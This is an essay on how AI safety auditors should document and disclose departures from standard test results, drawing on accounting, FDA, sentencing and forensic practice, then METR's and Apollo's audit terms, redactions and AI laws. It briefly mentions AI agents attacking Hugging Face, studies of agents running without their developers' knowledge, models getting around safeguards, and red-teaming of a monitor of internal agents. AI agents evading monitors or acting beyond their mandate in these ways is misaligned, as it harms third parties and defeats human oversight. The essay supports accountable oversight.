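Accountants who audit companies must also record evidence that counts against their opinion. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the British edition of a standard that many countries use, an auditor who finds information inconsistent with a final conclusion on a significant matter must document how they dealt with it. An auditor who departs from a requirement of the standards must record the reasons and explain how the substitute procedure achieved the same aim. Under the same rule, an AI auditor who planned to test a company's monitoring but read its incident logs instead would have to explain how reading the logs served the same purpose.

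The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215* requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions, along with records of what they did in response and how they settled differences of professional judgment. They should document more when the work requires more judgment. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. Team members can clarify the file in conversation, but their explanations can't replace written records.

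Both standards limit changes to the records after the work is done. The Financial Reporting Council warns that records made after the work are likely to be less accurate than those made during it. British auditors have 60 days after the date of their report to assemble the final file, and the American standard that takes effect on December 15, 2026 allows 14 days after the report's release. American auditors must then keep the file for seven years. They can't delete anything from it, and if they add something, they must record who added it, when and why.

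The British standard also lets auditors throw away superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. An AI auditor should keep at least their first estimate of the risk, because without it nobody can tell what changed the auditor's mind.

Investors don't see these files either, but supervisors, later auditors and government inspectors do, and PCAOB inspectors may judge the quality of the work. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They needed the files to see that these confident opinions lacked support. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

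The duty covers only contrary information that the auditor has noticed. An AI auditor who expects a model to be safe and never searches for incidents will have little to record. The auditor should therefore record in the file what they searched for, how long they searched, and what they found.

### Reasons that the public can read

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to let the public see disagreements among its drug reviewers. Under a policy from FDA (2002), neither a manager nor the reviewer could alter a scientific review once it was final. A manager who disagreed had to write a separate review or an addendum. In 2007 Congress added similar protection to drug-approval law, in 21 U.S.C. 355(l). When the FDA approves a drug, the drug's file must include a summary of disagreements with the company and within the review team, an account of how the FDA resolved them, and an explanation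 of any refusal to concur. If the active ingredient is new, the FDA must publish the file within 30 days. It names the staff who took part only if they consent.

The case of eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, shows how publishing dissent helps readers. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved the drug over the review team's objections. Ellis Unger, a senior official who thought the evidence too weak, appealed to the head of the agency and lost. The FDA published the arguments on both sides, so doctors and insurers could see that the approval was a close and disputed judgment.

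Such disputes are fairly common. A team led by Dalhousie University researchers found internal disagreements in a quarter of novel drug approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc*. TechTarget reports 155 disagreements, of which only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline. The rest were between disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. A medical reviewer and a statistician can evidently read the same trial differently, so an AI audit team of only machine-learning engineers may have little dissent to record simply because its members think alike.

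In June 2019 the FDA announced that it had begun to replace each discipline's separate review with a single integrated review. The new template has room for differences of opinion, and the FDA says it makes the rationale for a decision clearer. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the agency over the change, and drug companies also asked it to keep the detail. Their concern is reasonable because a dissenter who has to agree on the wording of a joint document with colleagues may end up with a much milder objection, even if the document is easier to read.

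The statute covers only approvals, so it doesn't require the FDA to publish the dispute behind a rejection. An AI auditor could leave the same gap by publicly explaining every departure that makes a system look safer while raising concerns only in private.

Federal judges have the duty closest to an auditor's. They start with a recommended sentencing range calculated from the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Under 18 U.S.C. 3553(c), a judge who goes outside the range must state the specific reason in open court and again on a written form. A judge who relied on confidential statements must say so. The public can hear the spoken reasons, but the form goes to the US Sentencing Commission and stays confidential. The Supreme Court added in 2007 that a larger departure needs a stronger justification.

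The federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Judges had to give reasons for departing from them both before and after the change, but the law professor Crystal Yang found that differences between judges' sentences roughly doubled afterward. Some of the new variation may have been justified, since judges could take more account of individual circumstances, but the requirement to explain departures clearly didn't keep judges consistent. Part of the trouble may be that the form for recording reasons lets judges tick boxes for very general ones. An audit form with a box marked "evaluation awareness" would be just as uninformative unless the auditor also had to say what the model did and how much that changed the estimate.

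### Dissent within an audit team

An audit team can unintentionally hide a disagreement. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a system is dangerous at 3%, 4%, 5%, 5% and 30%. The team might report "about 5%", which is the median. A reader would want to know about the 30% estimate, especially if the reviewer who gave it was the only one who had read the incident records.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for handling staff dissent. Employees who disagree with a draft decision can refuse to concur and attach their reasons. If the agency has already adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion", which sets out the agency's view, their own view and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A small panel reviews it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of its seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Employees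 can also ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment would withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Both technical arguments are now public. There is little public evidence on how often the procedure leads to better decisions. Because it depends on employees coming forward, it will miss objections from people who fear for their careers.

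Few AI audit teams could staff a panel, but they could bring in one reviewer from another organization under the same confidentiality terms. They could also publish the range of individual estimates and let any dissenter write a paragraph that colleagues may answer but not edit. Under the PCAOB standard, a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. In a team of three, readers inside the company will easily guess who dissented, so the dissenter should decide whether the paragraph is public.

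### How background information changes expert judgment

Even an honest record can be misleading if something irrelevant influenced the auditor's first reading. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and two colleagues tested this on five fingerprint examiners in 2006. They gave each examiner a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. But they told the examiners it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer arrested over the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this background. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one still called them a match.

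Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain Dror's result, even though the sample was only five people. In a later FBI study, examiners who saw the same pair again after several months repeated a match decision about 89% of the time. If each of Dror's examiners had an 11% chance of changing their decision, at least four of the five would do so in only about one in 1,500 experiments.

Dror's second experiment, run with the examiner David Charlton, is less convincing. Six examiners looked again at prints from their old cases, and some of the prints came with a misleading story, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed about 17% of their earlier decisions on those prints. This is not far above the FBI's figure for changes without any story, and the sample was again too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

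A larger experiment by Glenn Langenburg and colleagues found a different effect. They gave some of 43 fingerprint specialists a conclusion that supposedly came from a famous expert. Those specialists made fewer wrong decisions than the control group, but also fewer definite ones. Background information can clearly influence experts, but it may make them more hesitant rather than more error-prone.

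AI auditors see a lot of information that could bias their judgment. Before opening a transcript, they may know the developer's own conclusion, the release date and what a respected colleague thinks. Some of this information is relevant. An incident report is evidence about the model, but the release date isn't.

### Recording a first view before reading the rest

Forensic scientists use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner sees information. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise this description afterwards but has to record the change. An examiner who saw the suspect's print first could easily read its features into a smudged print from the scene. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other kinds of expert decision.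 They suggested ordering information by how relevant and objective it is, and by how strongly it could bias the expert.

An AI auditor could follow the same method in five steps:

1. A colleague who won't judge the system sorts the material and sets aside the developer's conclusions and other people's opinions.
2. The auditor reads the test results and the reading rule, then writes down an estimate of the risk and the reasons for it.
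3. The colleague releases the other material one item at a time, with transcripts and incident records first, then the developer's argument, and other people's opinions last.
4. After each item, the auditor logs the new estimate and what changed it, even if the answer is "nothing".
5. The auditor can correct an earlier entry by adding a new one, but can't overwrite it.

Here is an invented log. The last column gives the change in the odds that the system is dangerous:

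| What the auditor has just read | Estimated risk | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 5% | – |
| Record of the model getting around a safeguard | 10% | × 2.1 |
| Developer's explanation of the incident | 8% | × 0.8 |
| News that another auditor is alarmed | 15% | × 2.0 |

In the log, the other auditor's opinion moved the estimate almost as much as the incident did. That may be sensible if the other auditor has seen something new. But if both auditors now publish 15%, readers will think they reached that figure independently. The auditor should also report the 8%.

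The method has drawbacks. Starting with the test results may tie the auditor too closely to them, which is a particular danger when the tests are misleading. A second auditor could start with the incident records instead, and a large gap between their final estimates would suggest that the order mattered. Embedded auditors can't easily control what they hear from colleagues in casual conversation, so someone outside the company may have to make the first reading. There is also much more evidence that background information can sway experts than that unmasking makes them more accurate. Still, writing one line after each item takes little time, and the log is useful to readers even if it doesn't improve the judgment.

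### Money, access and personal ties

Some influences, such as conflicts of interest, last for the whole audit, so changing the reading order cannot remove them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual financial and other reports to be filed or furnished* (2020) includes a rule that allows credit rating agencies to have certain conflicts if they disclose the type of conflict and enforce written policies to manage it. The SEC bans other conflicts outright. For example, analysts may not help to rate a company whose securities they own. When one large agency discovered that an analyst had voted on such a rating, it reported the breach to the SEC, convened a new committee and eventually dismissed the analyst.

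An AI auditor who owns shares or options in a developer, or is negotiating for a job there, should not judge its models. A former job or a close friendship at the company may be acceptable if the report discloses it and a colleague without such ties checks the work.

METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The second restriction matters because an employee with shares could gain from a favourable report as much as the company would. However, METR uses a significant amount of free model access from developers. It could state what this access would have cost at normal prices, so that readers can see how much METR would lose if a company withdrew it.

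METR depends on companies even more for confidential information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR stands by its conclusions but disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings.

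METR's admission is unusually candid, and any careful auditor would drop some weak and minor claims, but METR mentions dropping only unflattering ones. Suppose an auditor has 20 weak, minor claims about a company, half of them flattering, and drops six of the unflattering ones. The report then contains ten flattering claims and four unflattering ones. Each omission is easy to defend, but together they make the company look better than the evidence warrants. An auditor could prevent this by applying the same standard to flattering claims and logging each dropped claim with the reason. The public report could then state how many claims of each kind the auditor dropped, without repeating them.

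### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. Guessers earned more for accuracy, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was high. On average, these other advisers suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about it discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know.

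The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that they felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning by disclosing their conflict of interest. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

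These results don't show that auditors should hide their conflicts. The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't refuse the conflict and had no reputation to lose. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, those who would have to disclose it tended to refuse, and their advice improved. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when clients could punish biased advisers. An AI auditor publishes under its own name and hopes to work again, so it is more like the advisers in these later experiments, provided readers can find out when it was wrong.

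Like the guessers, readers of an audit still don't know how much to discount. If an auditor discloses free model access and puts a risk at 5%, readers can't tell from the disclosure whether to treat it as 6% or 20%. A second estimate from someone without that tie would give them a comparison, and a developer or regulator could pay for one when the decision is important enough.

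## Confidential evidence, redactions and publication vetoes

An auditor who has read a company's internal records may have strong reasons to depart from a test result but be barred by contract from revealing them. METR was in this position when it published its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on November 5, 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

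### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR had access to Anthropic's staff and data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from training, test scores of unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

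The closest thing to a standardized result was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

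*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Readers can debate these explanations because METR was able to publish them.

METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The opening of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a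 year earlier.

METR's "about twice" is close to the index's 1.9, but METR still departed from the index by judging why the scores were rising, which an index can't show. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for policy, but it is one of the hardest for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

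### What a redaction statement can tell readers

A redaction statement is an auditor's public note of what was removed from a report, at whose request, and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR put one at the top of its assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions and that at least one finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them.

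A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said this table and notes in the text describe every redaction important to its conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because clear ones would have revealed the redacted information.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that competitors could use the missing details to speed up their research. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

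Redactions can make an auditor's case look weaker than it is. Readers of the assessment can see, for example, informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. A sceptic who sees the polls but not the training data could easily conclude that METR was too credulous. Mowshowitz instead concluded that METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR said much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous.

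An auditor could narrow this gap by giving two estimates, one with the confidential evidence and one without. Suppose the test results imply a 5% risk, the publishable evidence doubles the odds, and the confidential evidence multiplies them by another 4. The auditor would report a risk of about 10% from the public evidence and 30% from all the evidence. A reader who doesn't trust the auditor's reading of the confidential evidence could use the 10% estimate.

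Even these numbers can reveal some confidential information. If a rival learns that one secret forecast quadrupled the odds, they know the forecast was striking. METR warns its staff that just confirming that they don't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Reporting a single factor for all the redacted evidence together would reveal less than reporting one for each item.

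A statement that nothing important was redacted can also leave out relevant removals. In its May report on rogue AI agents, METR said that, except where noted, companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it explained that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it had not mentioned these individually because it judged none important enough. It also acknowledged a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. A count, such as "The companies removed 20 passages, of which six supported a main claim", would have helped readers see how much the statement depended on the auditor's judgment of importance, without revealing any secrets.

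### Vetoes, silent exits and editorial control

What an auditor can say about missing evidence depends on a contract that the developer helped to write. The public arrangements since 2025 differ mainly in what the developer can stop:

| Contract term | What the developer can do | What readers can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General veto | Block the whole report | Possibly nothing, not even that a review took place | METR's May and October 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
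| Silent exit | Withdraw before approving the use of its information | Nothing about the company that left | METR's report on rogue agents |
| Redaction only | Remove non-public information but not block the report | The conclusions and whatever evidence remains | METR's report on rogue agents, for companies that stayed |
| Redaction with a right to disclose it | The same | Also whether redactions occurred and mattered | METR's November assessment and the risk-report review published with it |
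| Right to explain limits | Restrict what the auditor sees | What the auditor could not examine | Apollo's work at OpenAI |

A developer's veto can mislead readers even if it wasn't used on the review they are reading, because they see only the published reviews. Suppose a developer invites ten reviews, three are alarming, and it blocks two of those three. The public sees one alarming review out of eight instead of three out of ten, and would reasonably think that problems are less than half as common as they are.

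Letting companies withdraw silently has the same effect. METR's report on rogue agents named four participating companies. If a fifth had joined and left after an embarrassing finding, the report would have looked the same. METR disclosed that companies could withdraw, so careful readers at least know this could have happened. The pilot otherwise improved on some of METR's earlier agreements, which required companies to approve certain reports before METR could publish them. Participants in the pilot received a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval.

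On October 13, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what independent auditors publish. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), negotiations involved editorial restrictions until October, Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

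New evaluators haven't yet shown that they can keep a secret, so there is a reasonable case for treating them more cautiously by checking their reports for confidential information. That doesn't justify a power to approve the reports, which would also cover their conclusions. A new evaluator that hopes to be invited back is the least likely to fight over those.

METR and Anthropic published their terms within two days of the Reuters story. METR's approach, dated October 14, includes the rights to say whether a company redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, both of which METR used in November. Anthropic wrote on October 15 that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. It said it would therefore give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions, and that METR would publish its results.

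Developers' best argument for redaction rights is that companies show auditors more when they can redact what gets published. Brinsa reports that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations, and the company would surely have shared less if METR could have published all of it. An auditor shown only what the company was happy to publish would add little, even if free to publish everything. This argument supports redaction, but not a veto over conclusions or a ban on mentioning the redactions, since neither is needed to keep information confidential.

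### When the auditor never sees the evidence

A redaction statement covers only what the auditor saw. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher, writes that the investigators' "north star" was publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. The investigators did not share the prompts or code behind their analysis, but Cotra thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

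Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected to the scope of this investigation. In a September letter to OpenAI, it cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms, provided data on only a single week of the agents' operation and limited other access. The office added that researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Cotra and the senator could both be right, because investigators can show readers nearly everything they found in one week of data and still miss what happened in other weeks.

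OpenAI's embedded assessments have led to a similar dispute. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced its four assessors, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported several restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

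OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the program plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but fell short of Altman's promise.

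Apollo had planned to investigate whether training gives models a reason to subvert their own alignment, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

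Outsiders can't tell whose account of the scope is more accurate. If Meinke's account is, Apollo may learn something about how training shapes a model, but it can learn little about whether models misbehave in internal use. Either way, readers learned of the problem less than three weeks after the announcement, in time to discount an inconclusive report. Apollo Research had insisted on a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Publishing the agreed scope word for word at the start would have been better still, because readers could compare it with what OpenAI provided.

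Auditors should report what they asked for and didn't get, as well as what they saw and couldn't publish. A list of refused requests needs little detail. An auditor can write, "We asked for monitoring records from six weeks and received one." Readers then have a much better idea of how well supported the conclusion is, and the auditor has revealed almost nothing about the company's technology.

### Secret software in criminal trials

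American courts have faced a similar problem with software that analyses DNA. When a sample contains DNA from several people, a program can calculate how much more likely the mixture would be if the defendant had contributed to it. Defendants have asked to examine the source code, and developers have objected that it is a trade secret.

New York City's crime laboratory wrote one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to lawyers for a defendant named Kevin Johnson, under a protective order that barred them from sharing it. Their expert, the computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations in a way its users might not notice. The laboratory defended the program, and its own staff would probably not have raised the issue in court.

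The protective order helped Johnson much more than anyone else. Other defendants had been convicted with evidence from the same program, but their lawyers could not read the details of Adams's findings. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organization ProPublica, which then published the code. The same problem would arise if a confidential reviewer found a fault in how an AI auditor reads transcripts. The developer in that case could correct its report, but everyone relying on the auditor's other reports would not know about the fault.

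Courts don't always order access. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order in *State v. Pickett*. The program's creator had said it contained about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, reading them all would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work, so access would be of little use to a reviewer who had only a week.

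A protective order works partly because the defence chooses the expert who reads the confidential material, and that expert wants to find mistakes. A judge can also exclude the evidence if the software's owner refuses to cooperate. In an AI audit, the developer usually decides who may see its confidential material, and if it refuses to allow a second reviewer, the first auditor's report stands.

### Can a second reviewer replace public reasons?

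Some developers may propose a simpler arrangement, in which a second expert reads the confidential evidence and the public accepts the auditor's conclusion if that expert agrees. How strongly this agreement supports the conclusion depends on how well the second expert can spot mistakes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the auditor has misread the secret evidence. The second reviewer accepts a sound reading 90% of the time. This table shows how likely a mistake still is after the second reviewer agrees:

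| Chance that the reviewer notices a mistake | Chance of a mistake after agreement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 18% |

In the middle row, for example, the auditor is wrong and the reviewer misses the error in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases, while the auditor is right and the reviewer agrees in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The auditor is therefore wrong in 10 of every 82 cases where they agree.

The 20% detection rate in the bottom row is realistic. In the exercise with sabotaged research records, a single auditor earned about 22% of the available credit for identifying flaws. A reviewer of an honest report may do much better, but nobody has measured this. At a 20% detection rate, a review barely changes how much readers should trust the conclusion.

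Publication gives more people a chance to notice mistakes. If ten outsiders each had an independent 20% chance of finding a mistake, at least one would find it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Real readers are less independent, and few reports get ten careful ones. But under the same assumptions, even three readers would find it about half the time.

A second reviewer also can't provide some other benefits of publication. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Public evidence also lets outside scientists help set safety standards and lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator and a second reviewer both publish only a verdict, a company can choose a lenient pair and nobody will be able to tell.

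Confidential review also carries risk, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. METR keeps the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by an animal codename. METR's *Updates* also mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Limiting access is sensible, but it means that many of an auditor's own colleagues can't check the work.

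A second reviewer is the best available check on evidence that can't be published. Even a mediocre reviewer can confirm that the redacted material exists and that the auditor described it fairly. Someone other than the developer and the first auditor should choose the reviewer, who should be free to say publicly that they disagree without needing approval. If the reviewer agrees, the auditor should present that agreement as one more opinion and still publish every reason that can be published.

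### Dangerous details and commercial secrets

Anthropic's October update gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Contracts often cover both kinds of information with a single right to redact, but the two kinds need different rules.

An auditor should withhold a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, even if the contract allows its release. The public would bear the harm, so the developer has no right to permit publication. When an auditor publishes the size of a training run, the developer bears most of the harm. It can therefore waive secrecy whenever it likes, and a regulator can reasonably ask whether the public's interest in knowing is greater than the company's loss.

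The two kinds of secret also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in October. Exact instructions for evading the monitor become much less dangerous once OpenAI fixes it. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A forecast for an unreleased model loses much of its commercial value once the model is out, while a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Each redaction should therefore carry a reason and, where possible, a date on which the developer has to justify it again.

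Anthropic's reason for the November redactions falls between the two categories. Information that helps rivals build AI faster is a commercial secret, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast will also see it as a hazard. The argument may be sincere, but it is also very convenient, because almost any useful fact about how a leading lab works could help a competitor. A second reviewer could test each redaction by asking whether a competent rival would do anything differently after reading the passage. A passage describing a particular change to the training method that AI suggested might well justify redaction, but one saying that most of the researchers interviewed named the same bottleneck, without identifying it, probably wouldn't.

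### Who should see what

In June 2025, METR suggested sharing information in tiers. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR listed government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information the public can't see. It also worried that disclosure could leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks.

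The same approach could work for an auditor's reasons:

| Who receives it | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The conclusion and its probability, with and without confidential evidence; the test results and reading rule; the kinds of evidence used; the auditor's access, conflicts and record; the contract terms; refused requests; the redaction statement |
| The regulator | The full report; every redaction with its reason and expiry date; any veto or withdrawal |
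| A second reviewer | The underlying data and transcripts; the analysis code; the auditor's log of estimates; interview notes |
| The developer | The full findings about its own systems, including dangerous details it needs to fix them |

The developer should not receive all the evidence, even though most of the secrets in it are its own. Interview notes could expose an employee who criticized the company in confidence, and the evidence from an audit of several companies will include secrets belonging to the developer's rivals. The second reviewer can read the interview notes with names removed.

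Dangerous details need a separate rule, because a regulator or reviewer doesn't need a working pathogen recipe to judge whether a model can produce one. As few people as possible should hold the recipe. A few specialists can examine it and report whether it would work.

The regulator's tier is the weakest part of this scheme in the United States, where the most detailed assessments so far have been voluntary. Whether an agency could keep such records secret also depends on trade secret law. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought members should want to read METR's full report. A subpoena would get the evidence to someone with power over the company, but companies that expect one after every candid assessment may show the next auditor less.

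Regulators and second reviewers should look hardest at redactions that hide alarming evidence. These redactions protect the developer's reputation as well as its secrets, and the auditor can't tell from the redaction alone which the developer cared about. A developer that redacts evidence of safety probably has a real secret to protect, because it is withholding something that would help it.

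## What AI laws, codes and standards require of auditors

METR's and Apollo's contracts with the companies they examine set the terms on which they may describe what they saw. A law or professional standard could set minimum terms that no contract could remove. As of December 2026, none of the main laws, codes or standards plainly requires auditors to disclose and explain a departure from standard test results. Several require auditors to show the basis for their conclusions, which should cover a departure, but an auditor could arguably comply without mentioning that the test results supported a different conclusion.

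### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched for an evaluator and found none.

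The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report on why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the developer chose them. All of these duties fall on the developer, so an evaluator could call a model with an alarming score harmless without giving a reason, and this would break no rule. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers, but not evaluators, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

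The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with auditors, although it covers very large online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. Each platform must pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. The auditor must describe the methods and main findings and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who can't reach an opinion on some point must explain why. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must also publish the audit report. If it removes confidential passages, it must give regulators the full text and explain the removals.

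Two of these rules would improve AI audits. The first would have required Apollo to explain why it drew no formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The second would have required developers to answer the many serious findings for which the Belfer Center team found no documented response. But in the first round of reports under the Act, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was then investigating. Those duties had become legally risky to judge, but they were also the ones where readers most needed an independent view.

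### State laws in the US

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" after January 1, 2029, without registering with the state. Covered audits are those of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. They would probably include checks on whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but might not include METR's opinion on whether a model can automate research.

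A registered auditor must give the company a report with the audit's results and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of those results". The report must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in evidence or access. If an auditor finds a safeguard adequate although it failed a standard test, that result is based on the auditor's own judgment, so on a strict reading the report has to explain that judgment. On a looser reading, the auditor could attach only documents that support the conclusion and leave out the failed test.

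An auditor who chose the looser reading would be hard to catch. The report goes only to the audited company, and the state agency investigates when somebody reports a violation. A company that has received an unfounded reassurance is unlikely to complain. The auditor's staff might, and the law protects them from retaliation if they do.

The same law comes closer than any of the others to requiring an error rate. When auditors register, they must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. The agency will publish these descriptions, though auditors may redact trade secrets. Auditors can avoid this requirement, however, by making no such claims.

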